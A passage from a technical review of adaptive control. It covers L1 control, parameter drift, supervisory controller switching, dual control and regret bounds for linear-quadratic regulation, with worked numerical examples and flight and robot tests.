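Nguyen compares several repairs on another unstable plant with a command of 1. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilizes the standard controller. Nguyen's own repair, the optimal control modification, uses a leak proportional to the square of the measured signal. It tolerates delays of up to 0.28 seconds, but the plant settles at 1.5 instead of 1. With leakage of the same nominal strength, the plant settles at 1.28, and with e-modification it settles very close to 1 but is prone to oscillation. All three repairs can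 stabilize the Rohrs plant if they are strong enough. The designer can calculate the right strength for Nguyen's method but has to find it by trial and error for the other two.

### L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation helps an aircraft recover quickly from damage, but it makes a model reference controller less tolerant of delays. L1 adaptive control is meant to avoid this compromise by letting the estimates change quickly while keeping the control input slow. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) argues that earlier repairs dealt with parameter drift but left the algorithms unable to limit the range of frequencies over which the controller acts, which was the underlying problem Rohrs and colleagues had identified.

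The method is easiest to follow on the scalar plant. The designer wants deviations to decay like e^(−2t), so write the plant as

dx/dt = −2x + u + σ

where σ = 3x + d stands for everything that differs from the desired behavior. The controller then does three things:

1. It runs a predictor, dx̂/dt = −2x̂ + u + σ̂, which receives the same input as the plant.
2. It corrects the estimate quickly, using dσ̂/dt = −g·(x̂ − x) with a large g.
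3. It passes σ̂ through a low-pass filter, which blocks fast changes, and subtracts the result from the control input.

The plant and the predictor receive the same input u, so u cancels out of the prediction error. The designer can therefore filter u without invalidating the stability proof for the estimator. A model reference controller is designed to cancel σ at every frequency, while an L1 controller cancels only the slow part. The filter's bandwidth, ω, is roughly the highest frequency it lets through. If ω is too low, the controller can't stabilize the plant. The designer checks that ω is high enough using the L1 norm, which is the largest possible ratio of a system's peak output to its peak input. The method is named after this norm.

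Hovakimyan and colleagues analyze the plant dx/dt = −x + u + σ, where σ is an unknown disturbance. When g rises from 10 to 1,000, the delay that a model reference controller can tolerate falls from about 0.1 seconds to 0.001. With the filter, the L1 controller's phase margin instead approaches 90 degrees as g increases. Phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain is 1.

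Their formula for the limiting case of very fast estimation also gives a surprisingly familiar controller for the scalar plant. With r = 0 and a simple first-order filter, it is

u = −ω·(x + 2·∫x dt)

This is a proportional-integral controller, a standard industrial design with fixed gains. Its integral term cancels a constant disturbance without any gain drifting. With the two 0.05-second lags, the loop is stable for ω between about 1.3 and 28 radians per second. The formula contains no estimate of a, but the designer still needs a bound on a, because ω has to be larger than a even without the lags.

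It's debatable whether this controller is adaptive, because it estimates only an input disturbance, which makes the loop linear. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014) considers this case.

### Testing L1 in the air

Dobrokhodov and colleagues recreated the Rohrs counterexample on a small drone. Their team included Lena Valavani, a co-author of the 1982 paper, and several developers of L1. They added an adaptive controller to the drone's commercial autopilot and inserted slow, lightly damped dynamics so that the phase lag reached 180 degrees at about 1.6 radians per second.

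In simulations that included the real autopilot hardware, a standard model reference controller tracked slow turning commands well. At a command frequency of 1 radian per second, it briefly became unstable and sent turn-rate commands of around 100 degrees per second. At 1.6 radians per second, its gains drifted until the loop failed. Adding the e-modification kept the controller stable, but it barely followed the reference model even at low frequencies. The L1 controller stayed stable throughout and tracked slow commands precisely, losing accuracy at higher frequencies as expected. Dobrokhodov and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might have improved the model reference controllers' tracking.

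Another test in the same simulation setup locked the left aileron. The L1 controller recovered in 15 seconds, the standard adaptive controller in about 20 and the e-modified one in about 35. When the aileron came free, the standard adaptive controller became unstable. The commercial autopilot alone also recovered in about 20 seconds, so L1's advantage over having no adaptive controller was small in this test.

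L1 has since flown on larger aircraft. NASA's AirSTAR program tests controllers on a turbine-powered, scaled-down model of a transport aircraft. In a flight on March 24, 2010, the L1 controller ran the inner loop for about 14 minutes, according to the University of Illinois' *March ’10 Deployment*. The team gradually removed the aircraft's natural stability until a disturbance no longer died out by itself, then locked two left elevator segments. The pilot could still fly the planned pattern. The developers' overview, *Applications in Flight Control*, also reports safe operation in stall and post-stall flight.

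Crewed tests followed on a Learjet. Airport Technology reports that the crew could recover the aircraft's performance after simulated failures with only minor changes to normal piloting technique, and that they made touch-and-go landings with and without failures. Enric Xargay, one of the researchers, described the handling as "quite consistent across failure configurations." These flights are good evidence that L1 controllers can work on real aircraft with serious faults, but weaker evidence that L1 is better than the alternatives. Showing that would require comparing it with well-tuned robust and adaptive controllers on the same faults.

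### The dispute over L1

Several prominent adaptive control theorists rejected the case for L1 adaptive control. In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) analyzed a simple plant with a measured state and concluded that the method's filter worsens the bounds on both performance and robustness compared with standard model reference control. They also objected to its very high adaptation gains, which make the update equation stiff, meaning it contains changes so fast that a computer needs tiny time steps to solve it reliably. They argued that high gains also make the controller less robust to unmodeled dynamics.

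L1's developers at the University of Illinois responded that the theoretical claims were "plainly wrong" and published a point-by-point rebuttal.

The linear example from Hovakimyan and colleagues suggests that which controller is more robust depends on the kind of model error. A model reference controller with g = 10 and an L1 controller with ω = 10 and very fast estimation suppress slow disturbances equally well. The L1 controller tolerates a delay of about 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.10 for the model reference controller. But the L1 controller becomes unstable if the plant responds 10% more strongly to its input than the model predicts, while the model reference controller remains stable however strong the response is. Reducing ω to 1 would let the L1 controller tolerate a response up to twice as strong as predicted, but slow disturbances would then have ten times the effect.

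## What if the parameters drift or jump?

The stability proofs above assume that the unknown parameters are constant. If they change, the guarantees get weaker, and the designer also has to decide how quickly the controller should discard what it has learned.

### What drift does to the proof

Take the scalar plant dx/dt = a·x + u from the third section and let a drift. The ideal gain k* = a + 2 drifts with it, and the Lyapunov function V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g) now changes at the rate

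dV/dt = −2e² − (k − k*)·(dk*/dt)/g

The new term can be positive, so V can rise. Suppose projection keeps k in a range of width M that also contains k*, and k* changes by at most ρ per second. The new term is then at most M·ρ/g. Since V can't fall below zero, the long-run average of e² is at most M·ρ/(2g). The error no longer has to go to zero, and the bound on its average size grows with the rate of change. With M = 6, ρ = 0.01 and g = 1, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.17.

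An average can hide large peaks. In the run that starts at x = 1 and k = 0 with g = 1 and no command, the gain k settles at 2.41 and x falls almost to zero. If a then rises from 1 by 0.01 per second, the gain doesn't follow, because dk/dt = x². After 141 seconds a passes 2.41 and the loop becomes unstable, but x is so small that it takes about another 140 seconds to grow back. By then a exceeds the gain by 1.41, and x shoots up to 1.4 before the gain catches up.

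While a keeps rising, a burst occurs about every 283 seconds. If a rose ten times more slowly, the bursts would be ten times rarer but just as large. Noise helps because it triggers the bursts earlier. If noise keeps x from falling below about 0.001, the first burst comes after three minutes and peaks at about 0.34.

Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove a similar result in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* for aircraft controllers that add adaptation to a gain schedule. All signals stay bounded if speed and altitude change slowly enough. They conclude that the tracking error is of the order of these variations. In the scalar example, the average of e² shrinks with the drift, but the peaks shrink only if there is noise.

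They also simulated an X-15 model with a schedule for 44 combinations of speed and altitude. Thirty seconds into a climb, the right-hand control surface lost 20% of its effectiveness. The aircraft went out of control with the schedule alone but recovered with both the schedule and adaptation. Adaptation without the schedule kept the aircraft stable but produced unwanted oscillations. This fault was a sudden jump in the parameters. A jump in k* raises V once, and if the parameters are constant afterwards, the original proof applies again from a worse starting point.

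### Three time scales

The loop should respond faster than the controller adapts, and the controller should adapt faster than the parameters change. For example, a loop that settles in half a second might adapt over ten seconds to a parameter that takes ten minutes to change. The MIT rule failed when the adaptation became as fast as the loop. If the parameters change as fast as the controller adapts, its estimates are always out of date.

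A sudden jump briefly breaks this order. The controller then has to recover before the next jump and before the growing signals cause damage.

### How fast to forget

Recursive least squares can follow a changing parameter with the help of a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1, which multiplies the weight of all earlier data at every step. In the simplest case, the controller measures the parameter directly, with noise. The estimator then settles into the rule

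new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × measurement

Its memory is about 1/(1 − λ) steps long. Noise with standard deviation σ causes a random error of σ·√((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)), and a steady drift of δ per step makes the estimate lag by δ·λ/(1 − λ). The table uses σ = 1 and δ = 0.001.

| Forgetting factor | Memory in steps | Random error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
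| 0.984 | about 60 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.009 | 0.23 |

The best factor for these numbers is about 0.984, but a designer can't calculate it without knowing the drift rate. If the parameter drifts ten times faster, the best factor is about 0.93 and the combined error roughly doubles.

Forgetting is dangerous when the signals stop varying. The estimator keeps discarding old information about every direction in parameter space, but new data provide information about only some of them. Take the plant y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) from the fourth section, again resting at y = 5 and u = 1, where the data provide information only about the combination 5a + b. Suppose there is no noise and the estimates are correct, at a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. With λ = 0.99, the uncertainty in the untested direction grows 23,000-fold over 1,000 steps, for example from 0.01 to 230.

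The input then drops to zero for one step, and a one-off disturbance adds 0.5 to the next output. Before the long rest, the same disturbance would have changed the estimates by about 0.005. Now it moves them from (0.9, 0.5) to about (1.0, 0.0), so the input appears to have no effect. A controller that divides by the estimate of b would command a very large input.

One remedy is to forget old data only when the data suggest that the plant has changed, but gradual changes are harder to detect. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) tested forgetting rules on a simulated plant whose response to its input changed mid-run. Forgetting began 50.2 seconds into the run when the change was sudden, but only at 75.1 seconds when the change was a drift that started at 50 seconds. With the sudden change, both forgetting rules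 gave better tracking late in the run than no forgetting or a frozen model.

### Keeping several models ready

After a jump, a controller can recover faster if it already has a model of the new situation. *Adaptive control using multiple models* (Narendra and Balakrishnan, 1997) describes a controller that identifies which of several environments it is in and acts accordingly. The environment is assumed to be unknown but constant, so the method is meant to adapt quickly after a change rather than track continuous change.

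For example, suppose the controller for the plant x(t+1) = α·x(t) + u(t) from the first section runs four models in parallel, with α equal to 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If the true α jumps from 1.2 to 2 while x is 1, the models' next prediction errors are 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. One step is enough to pick the right model and the controller designed for it. A single estimator with an adaptation gain of 0.1 would only have moved from 1.2 to 1.28 in that step. If the true value were 1.9, the controller could start an adaptive model at 2 and tune it from there.

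The drawback is the number of models. Covering one unknown gain between 1 and 40 in steps of 20% takes 21 models, and covering three such unknowns takes 9,261. In *Second Level Adaptation Using Multiple Models*, Han and Narendra also point out that the controller in these schemes uses one model and ignores the rest. Their alternative relies on the fact that if the true parameters start out as a weighted average of the adaptive models' parameters, they remain one.

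### When should the controller switch?

*Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching* (Morse, 1996) describes a supervisor, a high-level controller that switches candidate controllers into the loop until the output tracks a constant command. For each possible parameter value, the supervisor adds up the squared prediction errors, giving older errors less weight. *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) calls this total a monitoring signal. The supervisor then applies certainty equivalence again by picking the controller designed for the parameter value with the smallest signal.

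Switching every time the ranking changes would be risky, because rapid switching can destabilize a system even if each controller would stabilize it on its own. Morse's supervisor therefore keeps each controller for a minimum period, the dwell time. But this means keeping a bad controller until the period ends, and the state of a nonlinear plant may go to infinity before then.

Hysteresis avoids a fixed waiting time. In the version Hespanha and colleagues use, the supervisor switches when the current model's monitoring signal reaches 1 + h times the smallest one. With h = 0.5, the current model has to be 50% worse than the best. For linear plants, they prove the following:

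- If one of the models is exact and there are no disturbances, switching stops after a finite time and the output converges exponentially to its target.
- With bounded noise and disturbances, switching may never stop, but all signals stay bounded.
- With small enough unmodeled dynamics, signals stay bounded from any starting state within a chosen limit.

The proof for noisy plants requires switches to be rare enough on average. With ten controllers, h = 0.5 and squared errors that lose half their weight every 10 seconds, switches are only guaranteed to be at least 0.6 seconds apart on average. Increasing h makes switching rarer, but the supervisor then leaves a worse controller in place for longer.

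Two models may also predict almost equally well. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) blends the candidates' actions instead of choosing one. In its simulation, the parameters jump twice, and after the second jump part of the state stays close to zero. As a result, two of the candidates predict almost equally well, and the controller gives them nearly equal weight. A controller that chose only one might switch back and forth between them.

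### Judging controllers without a model

Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, proposed using past data to rule out controllers, possibly before they are used. This requires no plant model. A controller is "falsified" if the data show that it would violate the performance specification, and "unfalsified" otherwise.

To judge a controller that wasn't in the loop, the supervisor asks which command would have made it produce the recorded data. For a controller u = K·(r − y), this fictitious reference is

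r̃ = y + u/K

The supervisor then calculates a cost that compares the energy in u and in the error r̃ − y with the energy in r̃. It keeps the worst value so far for each candidate and switches when another candidate's cost is lower by a set margin. Wang, Paul and colleagues prove in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* that if the cost and the controllers meet certain conditions that don't depend on the plant, the system is stable whenever at least one candidate can stabilize the plant.

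However, past data can't rule out a future change. Jun and Safonov acknowledge in *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method* that the method supports no claims about the plant's future behavior.

### The wrong controller in the loop

A supervisor can temporarily use a controller that destabilizes the plant even when a theorem guarantees bounded signals. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, demonstrate this on the scalar plant dy/dt = y + u with two candidate controllers, K = 2, which stabilizes the plant, and K = 0.5, which doesn't. The command is sin t, and the supervisor can switch every five seconds. The stabilizing controller is in the loop at the start, but the supervisor replaces it with the destabilizing one.

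| Starting state | Time with the bad controller | Largest control input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1.2 million |

The fictitious references explain why a large starting state makes this worse. At the start of the second run, the command is about 0 and y is 10, so the good controller applies u = −20. The reference that would produce these data is 0 for K = 2 but −30 for K = 0.5. Signals this large look like terrible performance for a reference of 0, but quite reasonable performance for −30. Because the supervisor keeps each candidate's worst cost, the initial deviation counts against the good controller for the rest of the run.

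The theorem still holds, because an input of 1.2 million is bounded. Dehghani and colleagues also prove that the cost of a destabilizing controller can stay low as long as another controller is in the loop. The supervisor may therefore have to connect the destabilizing controller to detect the problem. They add that this may be unavoidable for any algorithm that assumes nothing about the plant.

When a controller has worked well for a long time, its later failure can take longer to detect. In *A Fading Memory Data-Driven Algorithm for Controller Switching*, Jin, Chang and Safonov simulate a plant whose response to its input suddenly reverses, which makes the current controller destabilizing. The original cost function divides by the energy of the whole past command. With a constant command of 1, that energy is 8,000 after 8,000 steps, so the signals must become very large before the cost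 rises much. If old data lose 10% of their weight at each step, the energy never exceeds 10. With the constants in their example, the signals then need to be only about a twenty-fifth as large to reach the same cost. Their algorithm also raises the cost limit after each switch, which reduces repeated returns to bad controllers.

A supervisor can also run on top of an ordinary adaptive controller. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues describe one in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. The adaptive controller generates candidate gains, and the supervisor disqualifies any that fail to shrink the plant's signals during a trial period, after an allowance for disturbances. If every candidate fails, all of them become eligible again, with longer trials and a larger allowance. On the Rohrs plant, with a constant command and the disturbance that had caused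 instability, the supervisor found a stabilizing controller after two switches. Trial length is a compromise, because short trials may reject a good controller and long ones leave a bad one in place. Rosa and colleagues warn that the transients may be unreasonable in practice even though the system is stable in theory.

*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) bounds the search for the right controller when one of N candidates matches a linear plant. The algorithm scores each candidate on whether the output diverges and whether the response to a random test signal fits the model. With high probability, it finds the matching controller in a number of steps that grows like N·log²N. However, unstable trials can compound along the way. If each failed trial doubles the state, ten in a row multiply it by about a thousand. As a result, the worst-case transient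 grows exponentially with about N·log N.

Sun and Jadbabaie cite an earlier result that such a penalty is unavoidable when a controller has to test unstable candidates. In their worst case, all the bad trials come one after another, which they consider very rare. In a simulation with 21 candidates, their algorithm produced a smaller transient than a classical supervisor, mainly because it ended a trial as soon as it detected instability.

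### Changing the controller in small steps

A model can fit the data perfectly under one controller and still lead the designer to choose a dangerous new one. Under u = −0.2·y, for example, the plant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and a model with a = 0.82 and b = 0.1 both give y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t). If the designer wants a faster response, y(t+1) = 0.3·y(t), the controller calculated from the model is u = −5.2·y. On the real plant, that controller gives a factor of 0.9 − 0.5 × 5.2 = −1.7, so the output changes sign and grows in magnitude by 70% at every step.

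A more modest target of 0.75·y(t) requires u = −0.7·y. The real loop then produces 0.55·y(t), which is stable but clearly different from the prediction. The designer can combine this measurement with the earlier data to calculate a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and can then safely take a larger step.

Unmodeled dynamics are another reason to change a controller gradually. The scalar plant with two small lags behaves almost like its simple model at a gain of 3 but is unstable at 40. Engineers therefore change the controller a little, collect data under the new one, update the model and repeat. Dehghani and colleagues note that a new controller is more likely to destabilize the plant if it is very different from the one it replaces.

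Small steps suit a loop that already works, but they may be too slow after a sudden fault. For example, if the parameter a in the scalar plant jumps from 1 to 10, a gain of 3 has to more than triple before the loop is stable again.

The problem is easier when the designer knows in advance when the plant will change. *A Switched Adaptive Control Framework for Aerial Manipulators Under Dynamic Transitions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a drone with an arm picks up and drops payloads of about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 kg in turn. The drone's adaptive controller switches regimes in step with the task. The experiment compares this controller with a version that uses one regime throughout. This tests how well a controller handles expected jumps, but not whether it can detect an unexpected fault.

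## Should the controller experiment, and what does learning cost?

Adding a test signal makes control worse now but can make it better later. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum generalized this trade-off as dual control, in which every input both steers the plant and produces information about it. In Annaswamy and Fradkov's summary, a good input combines probing, which improves the estimates, with caution, which allows for possible errors in them. They call finding the right mix "the grand goal of the field of adaptive control." Machine learning researchers call the same problem the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

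### One step with an uncertain estimate

Take the plant

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and the target output is zero. The designer doesn't know b. The current estimate is 0.5, with variance P. Certainty equivalence treats 0.5 as the truth and applies u = −2y, which should bring the output to zero.

The expected square of the next output is actually

(y + 0.5u)² + P·u² + 1

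Certainty equivalence leaves out the middle term, which grows with both the uncertainty and the size of the input. The cautious rule minimizes the whole expression, giving u = −0.5·y/(0.25 + P).

| Variance P | Certainty-equivalent input | Expected squared output | Cautious input | Expected squared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2y | 1 | −2y | 1 |
| 0.25 | −2y | y² + 1 | −y | 0.5y² + 1 |
| 4.75 | −2y | 19y² + 1 | −0.1y | 0.95y² + 1 |

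With no input, the expected squared output would be y² + 1. At a variance of 0.25, certainty equivalence is therefore no better on average than doing nothing, and at 4.75 it is far worse.

But the controller learns more from the larger input. Each measurement adds u² to 1/P, so if y = 1 and P = 4.75, an input of −2 cuts the variance to 0.24, while the cautious input of −0.1 cuts it only to 4.53. The cautious rule optimizes only one step ahead, so it assigns no value to this information.

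### How caution can stop the learning

If the designer doesn't know the sign of b and the estimate is zero, the cautious input is zero for every y. The next output is then the old one plus noise, which contains no information about b. The estimate and the input therefore both stay at zero, and the output wanders away from its target.

A small estimate can have nearly the same effect if b changes over time. With an estimate of 0.1, a variance of 4.75 and y = 1, the cautious input is about −0.02, and the next measurement lowers the variance by only 0.01. If changes in b add 0.05 to the variance at every step, the variance grows and the cautious gain shrinks further. Control engineers call this turn-off. On this plant it can last until noise pushes the output so far from its target that even a tiny gain produces a substantial input.

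A dual controller experiments when the information should reduce later error by more than the experiment adds now. For example, suppose b is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, y = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The cautious rule applies no input, and the expected squared outputs over the next two steps total 2.03. An input of 0.3 moves the output by 0.3 in one direction or the other, which is three times the noise's standard deviation, so the result almost certainly reveals the sign of b. This test raises the expected squared output at the first step from 1.01 to 1.10, but the controller can then bring the output close to zero at the second, for a total of about 1.1.

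### Why the exact solution is out of reach

An exact dual controller must choose each input for its effect on all later costs. Dynamic programming solves such problems by working backwards from the last step and finding the best input for every possible situation. Here the situation includes what the controller has learned so far. In the example with an unknown b, three numbers describe the situation (the output, the estimate and its variance), which is few enough for a computer to handle.

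The third-order plant from the fourth section has six unknown parameters. Its situation consists of five recent outputs and inputs, six estimates, and 21 variances and covariances. If each of these 32 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10³² situations. For each situation, the computer would have to compare inputs by averaging over every measurement that might follow. Engineers therefore use approximations, and the simplest is to add a test signal to a certainty-equivalent controller.

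### Regret

Regret is the extra cost that a controller accumulates because it didn't know the parameters from the start. Researchers have studied it most closely for the linear-quadratic regulator, which controls the plant

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise

at a cost per step of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The designer chooses Q and R to set how much deviations and control effort matter. If the matrices A and B were known, the best controller would be a constant gain, u = K·x, which the designer could calculate from a standard matrix equation (the Riccati equation). If J* is the average cost per step of this controller, the regret after T steps is the total cost minus T·J*.

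In the fourth section's example, the plant is y(t+1) = 0.69·y(t) + 0.5·u(t) plus noise, and the cost is y² + u². Without experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller's estimates stayed wrong, and it applied u = −0.62·y instead of the best input, u = −0.38·y. With noise of variance 1, the average cost per step is 1.53 for the best controller and about 0.09 higher for the certainty-equivalent one, so the regret is about 91,000 after a million steps and keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps T.

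### Where the square root comes from

Now add random test noise of variance s to the input, and assume that the estimates are already roughly right. For this plant, the costs are as follows:

- The test noise itself adds 1.38·s to the cost of each step, or 1.38·T·s in total.
- The noise reveals what the input does. After T steps, the squared error in the estimate of b is about 1/(s·T).
- The average cost is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the gain costs an amount proportional to its square. A squared error of v in b costs about 0.56·v per step. With v = 1/(s·T), that comes to 0.56/s over T steps.

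The total regret is 1.38·T·s + 0.56/s. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at s = 0.64/√T, where it is about 1.76·√T. The table shows this tradeoff for a million steps.

| Test noise variance s | Cost of the noise | Cost of estimation error | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13,800 | 56 | 13,900 |
| 0.00064 | 880 | 880 | 1,760 |
| 0.0001 | 140 | 5,600 | 5,700 |

A run 100 times as long has only ten times the regret, so the average extra cost per step keeps falling.

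This calculation is slightly optimistic because it assumes the controller has its final accuracy from the start. The designer can instead let the noise variance shrink like 1/√t, which also removes the need to know T in advance. Counting the larger early errors then gives roughly 2.5·√T. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) uses the same balance to derive square-root regret, apart from logarithmic factors, for plants with many states.

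### Optimism, robustness and simple noise

*Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, 2011) gave the first regret bound for this problem, using a method without test noise. The method keeps a confidence set of all plants reasonably consistent with the data. The controller optimistically picks the plant in this set with the lowest control cost and acts as if it were the real one. The cost is low if the choice is right, and if it is wrong, the plant responds differently from the prediction and the new data rule out the mistake.

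In the example, the data collected under u = −0.62·y fit every plant with a − 0.62b = 0.38. The easiest of these to control has a = 0 and b = −0.62, because its output returns to zero without any control. An optimistic controller whose confidence set includes that plant would switch off its input. The output would then follow 0.69·y(t) instead of dropping to zero, which reveals a. Together with the earlier data, this gives b = 0.5.

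Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved that the regret of their optimistic controller grows like √T, again apart from logarithmic factors. But finding the plausible plant with the lowest control cost is a non-convex optimization problem, and in 2018 nobody had a method that provably solved it efficiently.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, avoided that problem by combining test noise with a controller that is robust to the current estimation errors. They presented it as the first algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, has regret that grows more slowly than T. In their bound, the regret an estimation error adds at each step is proportional to the error, not to its square. An error of about 1/√(s·T) therefore adds about √(T/s) over the run. Balancing this against the T·s added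 by the test noise gives s = T^(−1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The extra test noise does improve the estimates. Dean and colleagues prove that their estimation error shrinks like T^(−1/3), and their lower bound suggests that an algorithm with square-root regret can't do better than T^(−1/4). After a million steps, those factors are about 0.01 and 0.03. A designer who also needs an accurate model, perhaps to plan a different task later, might reasonably accept more regret.

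Mania and colleagues showed that the excess control cost under certainty equivalence is quadratic in the estimation error, as in the calculation above, which improves the regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T. However, their theorem needs much more accurate estimates than the robust design does to guarantee that the controller stabilizes the plant. They conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate. A sensible controller could therefore start with a robust design and switch to certainty equivalence once its error bounds are small enough.

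### Simple noise is optimal

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proved that no algorithm can, in general, reduce the regret to the order of log T, which some researchers had conjectured was possible.

Their argument starts from what a nearly optimal controller can't learn. Under u = −0.38·y, the example plant behaves exactly like one with a = 0.728 and b = 0.6, because both give y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) plus noise, but the best controller for that second plant is u = −0.43·y. The controller must deviate from u = −0.38·y to tell the two plants apart.

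Let D be the sum of the squared deviations over the whole run. The deviations add regret proportional to D and leave a squared error of about 1/D in the estimate of b, which adds regret of about T/D. The sum of D and T/D is at least 2√T, however the algorithm chooses its deviations. Simchowitz and Foster prove that, for nearly every plant, any algorithm must have regret of at least order √T on that plant or on one close to it.

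They also prove that certainty equivalence with added random noise achieves the best possible growth in regret, including its dependence on the size of the plant. With n states and m inputs, the regret grows like √(m²·n·T). Ignoring other constants in both bounds, the factor in front of √T for a drone with 12 states and 4 inputs is about 14, compared with 64 in the earlier bound of Mania and colleagues. The improvement comes from re-estimating the parameters throughout the run. Ordinary disturbances are enough to learn how the closed loop behaves, and errors in that part of the model add only about log T to the regret. The controller needs the added noise only to learn the combinations of parameters that can't be distinguished under its own feedback.

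### What these bounds assume

Simchowitz and Foster assume that the plant is linear with constant parameters, that the controller measures the whole state exactly, and that the noise is random and independent from step to step. Above all, the designer must supply a controller that already stabilizes the unknown plant. Dean and colleagues also assume such a controller, and argue that this is not restrictive because a designer can find one in a separate experiment beforehand. But on an unstable plant, that experiment has its own risks. Starting without a stabilizing controller is a much harder problem.

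The constants can also matter more than the growth rate. Simchowitz and Foster's upper bound on regret includes the 5.5th power of a number that measures how costly the plant is to control. Doubling that number multiplies the bound by about 45. The actual regret may be much lower, but for a plant that is difficult to stabilize, the bound may guarantee little over a realistic run.

A regret bound also applies only to the total cost, so an aircraft could have low regret over a million steps and still exceed its structural limits in one of them.

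### When experiments aren't needed

If the designer knows part of the model, test noise may be unnecessary. Suppose b = 0.5 is known in the example and only a is unknown. Then a can be estimated from the closed loop under any constant gain, and the squared error falls like 1/t without test noise. The sum of 1/t over T steps grows like log T, and so does the regret. Over a million steps, the sum is only about 14. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, credits Jedra and Proutiere with proving this in 2022 for plants with a known input matrix and a known stabilizing controller.

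Liu classifies what is possible for a given family of plants when the controller receives only noisy measurements. The growth of the regret depends on how much the best controllers for two plants differ, compared with how easily the data can distinguish the plants:

- If every plant in the family has the same best controller, the regret stays bounded, because there is nothing useful to learn.
- If two plants have different best controllers but no experiment can tell them apart, the regret grows in proportion to T. In Liu's example, the unknown parameter affects only a state that no sensor measures, although that state counts towards the cost.
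- In all other cases, the regret grows either like log T or like a power of T between 0 and 1.

One of Liu's examples has regret of order T^(1/3), or about 100 for a million steps, ignoring constants. The best input is close to zero for every possible plant in this example, so a poor estimate of how strongly the input affects the plant changes the controller only slightly. If the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, with fixed weights, the regret never has to grow faster than √T, and partial knowledge of the plant can reduce this rate considerably.

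Liu's algorithm also doesn't need a stabilizing controller at the start. It sends strong pulses into the plant to find one, and restarts if the signals grow too large. On average, this adds only about log T to the regret.

### Planning to learn

*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, October 2026) presents a controller that accounts for future learning when it plans a robot's path, unlike random test noise, which does not depend on the task. The controller uses model predictive control, planning a short sequence of inputs, applying the first one and then planning again.

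The planner surrounds its intended path with a tube that contains every path the robot might take, given the possible parameters and disturbances. Most earlier methods of this kind use the current parameter uncertainty for the whole plan, although measurements along the way will reduce it. Srinivasan and colleagues forecast that reduction, so the later part of the tube can be narrower.

The forecast is possible because the worst-case error after a measurement depends on the planned path and the size of the disturbances, not on the measured value. Suppose the estimate of a parameter is off by at most 1, and each measurement of it is off by at most 0.2. The update rule moves the estimate about 96% of the way to the measurement, so the new error is at most 4% of the old error plus 96% of the measurement error, or about 0.23.

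The planner can calculate this before the robot moves. A second measurement lowers the limit only to 0.22, because the worst-case disturbance pushes the same way every time, which looks exactly like a different parameter value.

A gust of wind both moves the robot and distorts its next estimate. The planner tracks these effects together, which gives a narrower tube than adding their worst cases would.

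If the intended path stays clear of every limit by a margin calculated from the tube, the robot is guaranteed to stay within all the limits for the length of the plan. This holds for every parameter value in the initial range and every disturbance within the assumed bounds. It requires constant parameters, accurate state measurements, and a valid bound on the error from approximating a nonlinear robot with linear equations. A controller that replans indefinitely also needs conditions on where each plan ends. The method has no regret bound, and it doesn't solve Feldbaum's problem exactly, because it plans for the worst case rather than the lowest expected cost.

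The clearest test of deliberate probing used a simulated drone in an unknown wind, with disturbances that were weaker at higher altitudes. Srinivasan and colleagues ran the planner with and without an extra term that rewards accurate measurements. With the term, the drone climbed to calmer air, learned the wind more precisely and finished an average of 1.2 cm from its goal, compared with 3.4 cm without it. The setting favored this strategy because the detour led to much better data and had little downside.

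On another simulated drone, the planner took about 5 milliseconds per step, against a limit of 50. Two earlier adaptive planners took about 190 and 890 milliseconds per step, though they ended with tighter ranges for the unknown parameter. All three planners reached the goal.

The largest simulation was of a four-legged robot with 61 states and unknown damping in eight joints. The adaptive planner succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while a non-adaptive version stayed stable in only 24. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately included model errors larger than the assumed bounds, so the guarantee didn't apply. Adaptation still helped, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from forecasting the learning, because no other adaptive planner could handle a robot this large for comparison.

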